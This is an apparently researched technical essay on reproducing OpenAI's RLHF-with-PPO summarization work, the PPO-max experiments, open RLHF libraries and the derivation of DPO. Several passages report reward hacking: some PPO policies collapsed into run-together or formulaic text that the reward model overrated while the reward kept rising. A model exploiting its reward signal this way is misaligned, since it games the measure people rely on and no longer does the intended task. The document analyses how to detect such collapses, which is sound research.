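These outputs seem to come from OpenAI's own program, since the price the team quotes is for the one machine that could run it. If so, mistakes in the rewrite can't explain the failure, but several other things could. The released code works only with the 124-million-parameter model, while OpenAI's best summarization models were six times larger. Those models also used online data collection, in which labelers kept comparing new outputs as the policy trained, and OpenAI retrained the reward model 19 times. OpenAI released code only for the simpler offline method, where the reward model stays fixed. A fixed reward model wasn't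 trained on the strange text that a policy learns to produce later in training, and may well score it highly. Part of the data was also missing. The write-up doesn't separate these causes, which would have taken more than one run at that price.

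## Reproducing OpenAI's summarization results

In March 2024, Huang and new co-authors posted *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, which reproduces OpenAI's second attempt at summarization instead of the 2019 program. For that second attempt, described in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models of 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters on Reddit posts whose writers had added their own short summary, marked "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"). Labelers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only supervised training. The 6.7-billion-parameter model reached about 70%, or 65% after a correction for its longer summaries.

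OpenAI published the human comparisons, the weights of the 1.3-billion-parameter models and some code. The code's README, OpenAI's *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020), describes it as code "to run our models", and the code includes no training program. People reproducing the 2019 work could run OpenAI's training program and compare numbers. For the 2020 work, they had a long paper, a program that loads finished models, and whatever practices OpenAI had carried over from 2019.

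### Choosing a task small enough to debug

Huang and colleagues give three reasons why outsiders found OpenAI's RLHF hard to reproduce. Many subtle implementation details affect whether training stays stable. A general assistant's output is hard to judge, since it might be 800 lines of code. And training takes so long that a team can't try many fixes. Summarization eases the last two problems but not the first, because summaries are short, their mistakes are usually easy to see, and models train faster on short texts. Training still took a lot of compute in 2020, when reinforcement learning on OpenAI's larger model required about 320 GPU-days.

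Others had already tried parts of this. Hugging Face's *Summarization Example* covered only the reward model, a small GPT-2 that reached slightly over 60% accuracy. Weights & Biases' *Implementing RLHF*, a tutorial from January 2023, covered all three stages with the open model GPT-J. It reported a rising reward and a lower overlap with human summaries, as OpenAI had also found. It left readers to judge from samples whether PPO had improved the summaries.

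Huang's team used Pythia, a family of open models, at 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They trained every stage at every size with four random seeds and a single learning rate of 0.000003. At OpenAI, Stiennon and colleagues had tuned much more. For each reward model, they tried at least seven learning rates and between three and ten seeds and kept the best result, because the order of the data and the random starting weights both affected performance. They set the learning rates for PPO by "small amounts of experimentation and rough model size extrapolation". Someone who copied the published settings and ran them once would therefore be comparing one run with the best of several. Training four seeds and reporting all of them, including failures, gives a better idea of what a newcomer should expect. Huang's team still had to choose a learning rate, and they don't explain why they used 0.000003,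 which is lower than any rate OpenAI reports for these stages.

### Ends and beginnings of text

Several of the details concern where a text starts and stops. Huang and colleagues gave padding its own token and advise against using the EOS token for it. Supervised training leaves padding out of the loss, so if the two tokens are the same, the real EOS is left out too. The model then never learns to end a summary and often keeps writing.

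Each prompt contains the forum's name, the title and the post, followed by "TL;DR:" as a cue to start summarizing. Prompts are limited to 512 tokens, and cutting a longer one at token 512 would remove the cue and probably end the post mid-sentence. OpenAI's code removes the post's last paragraph instead, which shortens one of the team's example prompts from 519 tokens to 449. The prompt must also end directly after the colon, and the summary must begin with the space. Tokenizers of this kind usually store a word together with the space before it, so if the prompt ended in a space, the model would have to start with a form of the word it has rarely seen in that position.

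### One valid score per summary

The reward model's output layer produces a number at every token, but training only ever adjusts the one at the EOS token, and the others mean nothing. In a summary by a 1-billion-parameter policy that ends "leave me alone?", the last few numbers are:

| Token | leave | me | alone | ? | EOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output of the reward model | −4.63 | −3.93 | −1.83 | 0.24 | 0.65 |

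The score is the output at EOS, 0.65. Huang and colleagues found that the outputs before EOS are almost always negative, so a program that averaged them, or read the wrong position, would train the policy on a quite different score. The program finds EOS by looking for the first padding token and stepping back by one. If EOS doubles as padding, the search stops at EOS itself, and the program steps back to the question mark.

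The Weights & Biases tutorial uses the same published formula as OpenAI but trains a different reward model. Its code pads with EOS and reads the scores of both summaries in a pair at the same position, the last word of the longer summary, which is at or after the end of the shorter one. It also trains on every position after the two texts diverge. This is not necessarily wrong, since it gives the scores at intermediate positions some meaning.

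A summary that doesn't contain an EOS token by the length limit has no valid score. Huang's team noticed that OpenAI's released model always finished within 48 tokens, and worked out an "EOS trick" that could have taught it to do so. The procedure always samples 48 tokens (53 with Pythia's tokenizer, which splits text differently), replaces everything after the first EOS with padding, and scores the result. If there is no EOS, the summary gets −1. The sampling and padding steps are in OpenAI's code, but the −1 is a guess based on the 2019 program, which gave the same score to text without a period in the right place.

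OpenAI's 2019 program rescaled its scores so that −1 would count as a penalty. In 2020, OpenAI only shifted them so that the human-written summaries averaged zero. Huang's team does the same by scoring the whole supervised dataset and subtracting the mean, which leaves the spread of scores unchanged. In two published examples, the 6.9-billion-parameter reward model gives −3.4 and −4.0 to summaries from the small SFT model, so a summary that never ended would have scored higher, at −1. During training, the small policy has a reward model of its own size, whose scores may have a different range, but nothing in the method rules the problem out. It seems to have done no lasting damage. The trained models always learned to end their summaries, and the PPO model scored 2.9 and 1.3 on the same two posts, so −1 would have been a penalty there.

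Others can now use the trick without knowing where it came from. The example command in Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* documentation sets a penalty of 1.0 for a missing EOS token. It also uses the same learning rate and the smallest of the three Pythia models. A draft of the textbook *RLHF Book* includes scoring only responses that reach EOS in its list of implementation tricks.

### Dropout and the value network

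Dropout distorts PPO's probability ratios from the first update. Suppose a token has a probability of 0.20 at sampling but 0.26 during the update, because dropout has switched off different parts of the network. The ratio is then 1.3, although no parameter has changed. If the token's advantage is positive, PPO stops reinforcing it because the ratio is already above the limit of 1.2. Dropout also distorts the KL penalty, because two identical models can assign different probabilities to the same token, and the policy is then penalized for drift that hasn't happened. Huang and colleagues turn dropout off for PPO, and also in the two earlier stages for consistency.

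The 2019 program attached its value head to the policy. Stiennon and colleagues gave the value network its own parameters, because updates to a shared network could damage the policy early in training. In their comparison, separate networks reached a clearly higher reward but used more memory. Using separate networks also let them initialize the value network as a copy of the reward model.

The value network starts as a copy of the reward model, including its meaningless outputs. Halfway through a summary that will score 0.65, it may predict −5. Any advantage at the start must therefore come from what the inner layers have learned about good summaries. By the end of training, the value network estimates the final score from each token onward. Huang's team followed OpenAI in starting from the reward model and relied on earlier work for the claim that this improves the first updates. They didn't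 test it against the Weights & Biases tutorial's approach, which started the value network from the SFT model.

### Paper, code and guesswork

The team numbered 25 details and often noted where each came from. The main ones have these origins:

| Detail | Origin |
|---|---|
| Human summaries average a score of zero | 2020 paper |
| Value network starts as a copy of the reward model | 2020 paper |
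| Long posts lose whole paragraphs | Released code, and an appendix of the paper |
| Spread of the reward head's first weights | Released code, which the team trusted over the paper |
| Score read at the EOS token | Released code |
| Fixed number of sampled tokens, cut at EOS | Released code |
| No dropout, whitened advantages | OpenAI's 2019 work and the 2023 rewrite |
| Padding token separate from EOS | The team's own advice |
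| Score of −1 without EOS | Guess from the 2019 code |
| Supervised posts reused during PPO | Guess |

Misreading the formula for the reward head's initial weights can make their spread many times too small or too large. OpenAI's paper gives $1/(d+1)$, while the code uses a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d+1}$. For OpenAI's smaller model, whose width $d$ is 2,048, these are about 0.0005 and 0.022, a 45-fold difference. The two agree if the paper's figure is a variance. But Huang and colleagues print their correction in the paper's notation, as $\mathcal{N}(0,\,1/\sqrt{d+1})$, and a reader who takes the second number for a variance would get a standard deviation of 0.15, nearly seven times too large.

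If the head's inputs are around 1 in size, untrained scores vary by about 1 with the code's setting and by about 0.02 with the smaller one. OpenAI had found that the head's initial weights also affect the finished reward model.

OpenAI trained its policies on a million sampled summaries, but the supervised dataset has only 116,722 training posts. Huang and colleagues made what they call an educated guess that PPO went through those posts about 8.6 times. This conflicts with an appendix by Stiennon and colleagues, who used a larger dataset for PPO. Because PPO needs no human summaries, they filtered the posts without regard to the summaries, which left 287,790, and held out about 5%. A million samples is therefore fewer than four passes. Knowing this might not have helped Huang and colleagues much, because the README links only to the smaller dataset, and they would have had to filter the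 original Reddit data again.

The two reward models also trained on different amounts of data. OpenAI's paper describes 64,832 comparisons, but the training portion of the data Huang's team downloaded has 92,858. The extra comparisons probably come from later batches, which OpenAI describes as mainly for evaluation. OpenAI measured a gain of about 1.1 percentage points in accuracy for each doubling of the data, so the extra comparisons should raise accuracy by only about half a point.

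The list does not include the position of Adam's epsilon, which had mattered a great deal for matching OpenAI's 2019 numbers. Using the same position was apparently not needed to get good summaries from a different model at a lower learning rate.

### Results by model size

The reward models agreed with human choices more often as they grew:

| | 1B | 2.8B | 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on Reddit summaries | 62.8% | 66.9% | 68.9% |
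| Accuracy on news summaries | 62.7% | 66.5% | 68.6% |
| Agreement with GPT-3.5 | about 40% | 72.6% | 76.7% |

The Reddit figures varied by less than half a point between seeds and fit OpenAI's measurements quite well. Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling a reward model's size adds about 1.8 points of accuracy, which predicts a gain of 5 points from the smallest Pythia to the largest, and the team found 6. There is little room for further improvement, since OpenAI's labelers agreed with one another only 72% of the time on the training data. The reward models were never trained on news.

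Huang and colleagues evaluated the finished policies by having GPT-3.5 choose between each model's summary and a human-written one, with the order randomized. It chose the best 6.9-billion-parameter model's summaries nearly 80% of the time. It chose larger models' summaries more often, and the two larger models did better than the one OpenAI released.

This supports the paper's claim to have reproduced the way results improve with scale. It is weaker evidence that the new models are as good as OpenAI's. The 80% can't be compared with OpenAI's 70%, because OpenAI's judges were people. Both winning models are also at least twice the size of the 1.3-billion-parameter model they beat, and OpenAI never released its larger one. GPT-3.5 seems a doubtful judge, especially of the smallest models. It agreed with the 1-billion-parameter reward model less than half the time, although that reward model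 agreed with people 63% of the time. A policy trained with that reward model could therefore lose GPT-3.5's comparisons for reasons that have little to do with quality.

Length also complicates the comparison, because PPO made the summaries longer and GPT-3.5 preferred longer ones. OpenAI had the same problem with human judges, and attributed about a third of its larger model's lead over supervised training to length. When Huang's team compared summaries of similar length, PPO still beat supervised training at every length, so length doesn't explain all of the improvement.

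### Two runs that went wrong

At 1 billion parameters, two PPO runs drifted far from the SFT model, to KL divergences of about 50 and 85. GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the human ones less than 20% of the time. The policy had learned to write summaries without spaces, with openings like "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedme", so judge error explains little of the low preference rate.

PPO maximizes total reward, and these runs achieved a higher total reward than the others. The KL penalty strength β was 0.05, so a divergence of 50 subtracted 2.5 points from the reward and one of 85 subtracted about 4.3. The reward model must have given the run-together text enough extra points to offset this penalty. OpenAI's final policies had the same β but ended at divergences of 18 and 14, so each lost less than a point. Stiennon and colleagues had deliberately produced similar failures by training against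 an earlier reward model with a weaker KL penalty. At a divergence of 250, their policy wrote misspelled complaints in one fixed pattern, many ending in "pls halp", which still gave the rough gist of the post.

As far as anyone can tell, the program had no bugs, and a fixed list of settings would not have prevented this, because the other runs used the same settings. Someone watching only the reward would have picked the two worst models. The team caught them by checking the KL divergence, asking a judge outside the training loop and then reading the text. A paper can recommend these checks, but people also have to know how large a KL divergence is too large for their task, and they learn that from published examples like these.

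### The one detail tested

The 2024 paper lists reward whitening as optional, and the team trained models with and without it. Whitening made the summaries shorter and lowered their win rate when GPT-3.5 was the judge. At similar lengths the two versions did about equally well, so whitening appears to affect length but not quality. A newcomer who compared only the overall win rates would conclude that whitening makes summaries worse, and would be tuning for length without realizing it.

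Huang and colleagues report no such test for the other PPO details. Some hardly need one because the argument for them is close to arithmetic, as with dropout and the probability ratio. For others, such as the −1 or the starting point of the value network, the paper shows that a program containing them works, but not how much worse it would be without them or whether half the details would have been enough.

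### Three and a half years

OpenAI posted its paper on September 2, 2020, and the reproduction followed on March 24, 2024. Hidden know-how doesn't account for the whole gap, because Pythia, cheap judges like GPT-3.5, and the H100 GPUs the team used didn't exist in 2020. Interest was also lower. Weights & Biases introduced its tutorial by saying that ChatGPT had made RLHF a hot topic, and ChatGPT came out more than two years after the summarization paper.

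The work still suggests that undocumented know-how was a real barrier. Huang had already helped compile two long lists of PPO details, and he had OpenAI's labels, a finished model and its code to examine. His team nevertheless had to guess at parts of the training program, and two of their runs collapsed. A group without that background would have had a harder time. The Weights & Biases tutorial, which made several different choices and left it unclear whether its model had improved, is probably a fair example of such an attempt.

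The team's guesses were also good enough to reproduce OpenAI's trends, even though its posts, amount of preference data, learning rates and base model differed from OpenAI's. Reproducing the result required much less than reproducing a program's exact numbers, which had meant finding every discrepancy, down to the placement of a constant. Once the code was public, the next group could start from a working version.

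The reproduction did not test the part of the project that relied most on people, because Huang's team downloaded OpenAI's human comparisons and did not have to learn how to produce them. Collecting them had taken thousands of hours of labelers' time. In the 2019 work, labelers had rewarded summaries that the researchers themselves thought were poor. To prevent this, Stiennon and colleagues trained each labeler on examples with known answers, answered questions in a shared chat room, held office hours and video calls, and dismissed those who did worst. In their written instructions, they listed six qualities of a good summary but told labelers that there was no fixed rule for trading them off, and that this was "something you'll pick up through practice and feedback on our website". The researchers needed practice as well. They agreed with one another on about 65% of the hardest comparisons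 and 80% of the easiest, and on about 95% of those they had talked over together. This know-how is much closer to what Collins found in laser laboratories than anything in the PPO code.

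## PPO-max and the open training libraries

Huang's team measured the effect of only one PPO detail, reward whitening, when they reproduced OpenAI's summarizer. Zheng, Dou and colleagues at Fudan University and ByteDance had already tested many of the others on a chat model in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (July 2023). They compared the parts of PPO separately and combined the best into a version they named PPO-max. They also released their code and reward models, because they thought the lack of open implementations was holding research back.

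The team's policy was a 7-billion-parameter Chinese model, fine-tuned on a million instruction examples. They then trained it on 20,000 prompts about helpfulness and 8,000 about avoiding harm. To save time, they ran most comparisons on part of their data and stopped each run once they had enough evidence. The results are therefore better evidence of how stable training was than of how good the finished models were.

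One finding concerned the reward model. Its accuracy hardly improved after the first 200 of 1,000 training steps, yet PPO gave poor results when it started from the 200-step version. Someone who stopped when accuracy leveled off, which is normal practice, would have got a worse assistant with no obvious cause. (The paper prints the reward model's loss twice. The first version lacks its minus sign, as OpenAI's did in 2019, and the second has the wrong sign on an added term for imitating preferred responses.)

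### Spotting a collapse

With plain PPO, the reward kept rising and the losses stabilized, as they would in a successful run. But when people and GPT-4 compared the policy's responses with the SFT model's, higher rewards did not mean better responses. The policy had learned to produce patterns that the reward model overrated throughout its responses.

Zheng and colleagues compared the training curves of good and bad policies and found three more informative signals: the KL divergence from the reference model, the average length of responses, and perplexity. Perplexity measures how uncertain the model's predictions of its own text are. A perplexity of 10 is equivalent to choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Collapsed policies produced longer responses with lower perplexity because they assigned very high probability to a few patterns. The distribution of rewards kept its shape while training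 was stable and grew a long tail after the collapse.

A program can easily record these metrics, but someone still has to interpret them. Response length and perplexity shifted in similar ways early in every run, including the stable ones, and the team suspected that a bias in the reward model was the cause. They gave no threshold for distinguishing normal drift from a collapse.

### Testing the parts of PPO

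The team tried several ways to keep extreme scores from dominating an update. One was to normalize and clip the rewards:

$$\tilde r = \text{clip}\left(\frac{r-\mu}{\sigma},\,-\delta,\,\delta\right)$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards, which PPO-max computes from a running record of past batches. One tested threshold was $\delta = 0.3$. If scores follow a bell curve, about three-quarters lie more than 0.3 standard deviations from the mean, so most responses get exactly 0.3 or −0.3. The policy then learns little more than whether a response was above or below average, and a response that the reward model wildly overrates gets no more than 0.3. This steadied training for a while, but the warning signals kept rising, which suggested that collapse was only delayed.

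Zheng and colleagues found that only the KL penalty and an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for keeping its choices varied, kept long runs stable. They recommended the KL penalty because the entropy bonus was so sensitive that training failed when they changed its clipping threshold by 10%. They gave the KL penalty a weight of 0.05 and found it critical, while Anthropic had used 0.001 and seen little effect. The two weights are not directly comparable, since each depends on the scale of the rewards.

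The clipped probability ratio, which is what most people mean by PPO, did not stabilize training as the KL penalty did, and changing its threshold had little effect. This fits the earlier evidence from simulated robots that having some limit on the policy matters more than using PPO's particular one. Other robot results did not carry over. For example, dividing rewards by a running standard deviation had clearly helped the robots, but here the training curves looked the same with and without it.

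The Fudan team also compared starting the value network from the reward model with starting it from the SFT model, which Huang's team later left out. Both converged to similar results. Training the value network before the policy began to change helped, because it kept the first advantages from being mostly noise. Starting the policy from a model without supervised fine-tuning failed badly.

PPO-max puts these choices together:

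| Choice in PPO-max | Purpose or measured effect |
|---|---|
| Normalized and clipped rewards | Limits extreme scores; steadier training for a time |
| KL penalty | Keeps the policy near the SFT model; stable over long runs |
| Value network copied from the reward model and trained first | Smoother start |
| Small buffer of stored responses | Keeps the training data close to the current policy |
| Limit on the size of gradients | No clear difference |
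| Clipped value loss | Conflicted with changes to the advantages |
| Some ordinary pretraining text | Reduced the loss of knowledge on C-Eval, a Chinese exam benchmark |

With these settings, training remained stable for 10,000 steps. Combining more tricks did not always help. Zheng and colleagues reported that training converged when they either divided the rewards by their standard deviation and clipped the value loss, or normalized and clipped only the rewards and advantages. They advised against mixing methods, but PPO-max matches neither combination, since it normalizes and clips rewards and also clips the value loss. They refer readers to their code for the more detailed settings.

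People preferred the resulting English model to the SFT model on 62% of prompts about harm and preferred the SFT model on 5%. On requests for help, the figures were 44% and 30%. GPT-4 also compared the team's models with ChatGPT (the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo) on prompts about harm. PPO-max reduced the share of comparisons lost to ChatGPT from 45% to 24% in English and from 37% to 29% in Chinese. Zheng and colleagues describe their models' performance as comparable to ChatGPT's in the introduction, but later acknowledge that the models still lag behind it. These tests did not include a model trained with plain PPO, so they show that RLHF improved on supervised training but not how much PPO-max's choices contributed.

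### Tricks as software

Most people who train with PPO never collect such findings, because they install a library that already contains some of them. Early libraries included TRL, from Hugging Face, and trlX, from the research group CarperAI. Hugging Face described an older version of TRL's PPO program as heavily inspired by OpenAI's summarization work. The current version follows Huang's 2024 reproduction, so details that OpenAI left in its code have reached an installable package by way of a rewrite and a paper. To test it, Hugging Face trained the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model with one published command. GPT-4o mini, as judge, preferred the PPO-trained model's summaries 64.7% of the time, compared with 33.0% for the SFT model. This was one successful run, at a model size where two of Huang's runs had collapsed.

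Microsoft's DeepSpeed team released a script that runs all three stages of InstructGPT's training. In *DeepSpeed-Chat*, Yao, Aminabadi and colleagues (2023) included two steps that they said others often omitted. One mixes pretraining text into PPO, and the other keeps a running average of the policy's weights, which OpenAI said often gives better responses than the final weights. They measured speed and cost in detail, but their evidence for the models' quality is a sample conversation.

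OpenRLHF, an open project whose contributors include engineers at several Chinese technology companies, went further in publishing its choices. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *OpenRLHF*, list eleven tricks with little explanation and refer readers to a blog post for details. The usual reasons for them are:

| Trick | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|
| Read the reward only at the end-of-text token | The reward model's earlier outputs mean nothing |
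| Treat each token as a separate action | Otherwise every token in a response gets the same credit |
| KL penalty | The policy drifts toward text that the reward model misjudges |
| Add a pretraining loss, scaled to the policy loss | The policy forgets what it learned in pretraining |
| Normalize rewards | Reward models score on arbitrary scales |
| Normalize advantages across all GPUs | Each GPU would otherwise use its own average |
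| Raise the learning rate gradually, then lower it | Early steps can be too large, and late ones too noisy |
| Start the value network from the reward model | A new value network predicts badly |
| Use a lower learning rate for the policy than for the value network | The policy changes faster than the predictions can follow |
| Freeze the policy at first | Early updates would rely on bad predictions |
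| Generalized advantage estimation | Raw returns are noisy, and value predictions are biased |

Normalizing advantages across GPUs is easy to get wrong, and the mistake doesn't raise an error. Suppose one GPU has advantages of 1 and 3, and another has −3 and −1. If each GPU subtracts its own mean and divides by its own standard deviation, each gets −1 and 1. The token with an advantage of 1 did better than expected but now has a negative advantage, and the token with −1 now has a positive one. If both GPUs use the mean and standard deviation of all four values, the results are 0.45, 1.34, −1.34 and −0.45, and every sign is correct.

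Hu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with their settings, and reward rose steadily while KL divergence stayed stable. GPT-4 preferred its responses to the SFT model's 63.5% of the time. They didn't report runs with individual tricks removed, so it's unclear which of the eleven were necessary. Freezing the policy, starting the value network from the reward model and giving it a higher learning rate all protect the policy from poor value predictions, so a run with two of these tricks may not need the third.

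### Fitting four models into memory

Even with the right settings, a newcomer could be unable to run PPO because its four models may not fit on the available GPUs. In 16-bit numbers, a frozen model with 7 billion parameters takes 14 gigabytes. Training one with Adam usually takes about 16 bytes per parameter, or 112 gigabytes, because training also requires storing gradients, running averages and a more precise copy of the weights. Two models in training and two frozen ones therefore need about 252 gigabytes, not counting the memory needed to process text, while the larger version of Nvidia's A100 has 80 gigabytes.

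Microsoft's ZeRO method splits these numbers among several GPUs so that no single GPU has to hold them all. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices called adapters. *Investigating on RLHF methodology* (Kutalev and Markoff, 2024) describes using both methods at the Moscow company SaluteDevices. The team loaded only the SFT model in full and represented the other three models as adapters and output layers on top of it.

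Earlier versions of TRL saved memory by making the value network an extra output on the policy, as OpenAI's 2019 program did. Hu and colleagues point out that this prevented users from initializing the value network from the reward model. TRL's current program takes a separate value network.

Yao and colleagues estimated that generating responses is about 20% of the computation in PPO but can take most of the time, because the model has to run once for every token. DeepSpeed-Chat switches the policy between one memory layout for generating and another for training. On eight 80-gigabyte A100s, the PPO stage for a 13-billion-parameter model took nine hours and cost about $290. Those figures are for a single pass through about 132,000 prompts, and the library's examples use a reward model of only 350 million parameters, about a seventeenth the size of OpenAI's.

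OpenRLHF put the four models on different GPUs and generated text with vLLM, a library built for fast generation. With a 70-billion-parameter model and 32 GPUs, it processed 1,024 prompts in 75 minutes, compared with 173 minutes for DeepSpeed-Chat. Hu and colleagues had to fix bugs in DeepSpeed-Chat before they could run this comparison. By October 2026, OpenRLHF's example PPO command ran all the models on the same GPUs again, with options that put idle components to sleep.

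When training is faster and cheaper, a team can try more fixes, so missing know-how matters less. But the speedup also introduced a new detail to get right. According to OpenRLHF's *RL Training Guide*, vLLM and the training program can give the same token slightly different probabilities because they do the arithmetic differently. PPO then learns from responses generated by a slightly different policy than the one it is updating. OpenRLHF offers three ways to correct for this, but the user has to turn the correction on and choose one.

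### Conflicting advice on normalization

Zheng and colleagues recommended controlling instability through the rewards, because advantage clipping was harder to tune. When Kutalev and Markoff tried Zheng and colleagues' running normalization of reward scores, training often diverged suddenly. They got much better results by normalizing the advantages within each batch, as TRL and trlX did. *Is DPO Superior to PPO For LLM Alignment?* also lists advantage normalization among the key factors for good PPO results, and OpenRLHF's list includes both reward and advantage normalization.

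Part of the explanation may be that normalizing advantages gives every batch the same spread, so the size of the updates stays about the same throughout training. This makes it easier to find a learning rate that works for a long time, but it causes trouble once the policy has stopped improving. If the advantages had a standard deviation of 2 early on and 0.1 at the end, normalizing would scale both to 1. The late differences, which may be mostly noise, would be amplified 20 times as much as the early ones. Kutalev and Markoff saw their model slowly deteriorate at this stage. They had to lower the learning rate or stop early, and they used falling scores on standard benchmarks as the signal to stop.

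Their result doesn't show that PPO-max fails, because they describe testing only its score normalization. Their reward model was also weak. For most types of task, it did no better than chance on pairs of responses from their own SFT model where people preferred the shorter one. The Fudan team had trained its reward model on Chinese pairs that differed clearly in quality. Either difference could explain why the same normalization worked for one team and not the other, and neither paper has an experiment that would show which one does.

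As with the simulated robots, a list of tricks is specific to the setup it was developed on. A new team can find out which tricks it needs only by running PPO, recognizing what kind of failure occurs and changing the right thing.

### PPO in the libraries of 2026

The libraries still support PPO, but to different degrees. According to Hugging Face's March announcement, *TRL v1.0* (2026), the stable part of the library covers supervised training, DPO, reward models, and two reinforcement learning methods without a value network, GRPO and RLOO. PPO is in the experimental part, where Hugging Face doesn't promise to keep the interface unchanged. The trainer list in Hugging Face's *TRL* overview also shows vLLM support for GRPO and RLOO but not for PPO.

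OpenRLHF still uses PPO by default, although the main example in its guide uses a method without a value network. Hugging Face's comparison of libraries also lists PPO in veRL, OAT and torchtune, and in LLaMA-Factory through TRL. PRIME-RL and PipelineRL offer only methods like GRPO. Neither trlX nor DeepSpeed-Chat appears in the comparison.

The two best-documented programs have quite different settings, and both differ from the Fudan experiments:

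| | Fudan experiments | TRL | OpenRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty strength | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| λ in the advantage estimate | 0.9 | 0.95 | 1.0 |
| Value clipping range | varied | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Reward normalization | on in PPO-max | off | optional, on in the PPO example |
| Policy learning rate | 0.0000005 | 0.000003 | 0.0000005 in the PPO example |

Some defaults make sense only for the task they came from. TRL's program generates 53 tokens by default, the length Huang's team used for Reddit summaries. The best value of λ also depends on response length. With λ at 0.95 and no discounting, the final score's direct contribution to the first token's advantage is multiplied by 0.95 for each later token. This leaves about 7% of the score in a 53-token summary and practically none in a 500-token answer, where the advantages of early tokens depend almost entirely on the value network's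 predictions. OpenRLHF's λ of 1 gives the score full weight at any length but makes the estimates noisier. Users of either program who don't know this can get worse results on long answers and have no idea why.

Libraries have also begun to help users diagnose some problems. OpenRLHF warns users who combine the KL penalty with an unsuitable formula for estimating it. Hugging Face plans for TRL to detect problems during training and suggest a remedy, such as a lower learning rate when too many probability ratios fall outside the range from 0.8 to 1.2. But TRL's current debugging advice for PPO is still that the total reward should keep going up if training works, though it also kept going up in the collapsed runs at Fudan and in Huang's reproduction.

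Libraries made PPO much easier to reproduce without changing its objective. Users no longer have to discover the end-of-text penalty or write code to coordinate four models. They can start from a command that someone else has run successfully. This is strong evidence that much of the barrier came from missing code rather than from the mathematics of PPO. However, users now depend on people continuing to maintain the software. The 2024 OpenRLHF paper prints a complete command for training a 70-billion-parameter model, but the current version no longer accepts that command because the project has renamed its options.

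## Direct Preference Optimization as a few lines of loss

In May 2023, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues at Stanford University proposed a method in *Direct Preference Optimization* that needs much less of the know-how behind PPO. It keeps the preference data and the objective of RLHF but replaces the reward model and the reinforcement learning with one classification loss on pairs of responses. This loss follows from the RLHF objective in a few steps of algebra.

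### The best policy for a given reward

To keep the formulas short, $\pi(y)$ stands here for $\pi(y\mid x)$ and $r(y)$ for $r(x,y)$. For one prompt and any reward function, the RLHF objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

Dividing by $-\beta$ turns this into a minimization. Since $r/\beta$ is the logarithm of $e^{r/\beta}$, the reward then fits into the same fraction:

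$$\min_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}\right]$$

This would be the KL divergence between the policy and the denominator if the denominator were a probability distribution. It isn't one, because its values don't add up to 1 over all possible responses. Dividing it by their sum, $Z(x)$, solves the problem:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

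The division changes the objective only by $\log Z(x)$, which doesn't depend on the policy. The rest is the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$, which is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$, which multiplies each response's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1.

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses:

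| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Best policy, β = 1 | Best policy, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| C | 0.20 | 2 | 0.53 | 0.80 |

With the smaller β, the reward counts for more and the best policy is further from the reference model.

The sum $Z(x)$ is easy to compute over three responses, but a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about $10^{235}$ possible responses of exactly 50 tokens. Nobody can compute that sum, and even estimating it takes a lot of computation. Researchers had therefore known the formula for years but found limited practical use for it. Rafailov and colleagues credit earlier work going back to a 2007 paper on robot control. Korbak and colleagues had applied the formula to language models in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022), treating the reference model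 as a prior belief and the reward as new evidence. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) describes this structure as classical in relative-entropy policy search, an older family of reinforcement learning methods.

### Solving for the reward

DPO uses the formula in the other direction. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of its best policy:

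$$r(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The reward still contains the sum $Z(x)$, but the Bradley–Terry model, the formula for preferences behind RLHF, uses only the difference between two rewards, $r(y_w) - r(y_l)$. Both responses answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same $\beta\log Z(x)$, and the subtraction removes it. This leaves the probabilities of the two responses under two models, which a program can compute directly.

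Putting the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of the unknown $\pi^*$ gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\big[\log\sigma(\hat r_w - \hat r_l)\big], \qquad \hat r_w = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}, \qquad \hat r_l = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}$$

This is the reward model's loss from RLHF, with β times a log-ratio in place of the reward model's score. Rafailov and colleagues call that quantity the implicit reward, and their paper is subtitled "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model".

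Rafailov and colleagues prove that a log-ratio can represent every reward a separate model could learn, up to an amount that depends only on the prompt. Adding such an amount changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy, so rewards that differ only in this way are equivalent. Each group of equivalent rewards contains exactly one pure log-ratio, the one for which $Z(x) = 1$. OpenAI's 2019 program removed the same ambiguity by rescaling the scores, while DPO removes it by writing the reward as a log-ratio.

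The proof assumes that the reference model gives every response a nonzero probability, and the derivation assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula. Even if both assumptions hold, training on a limited set of pairs may not get close to the best policy.

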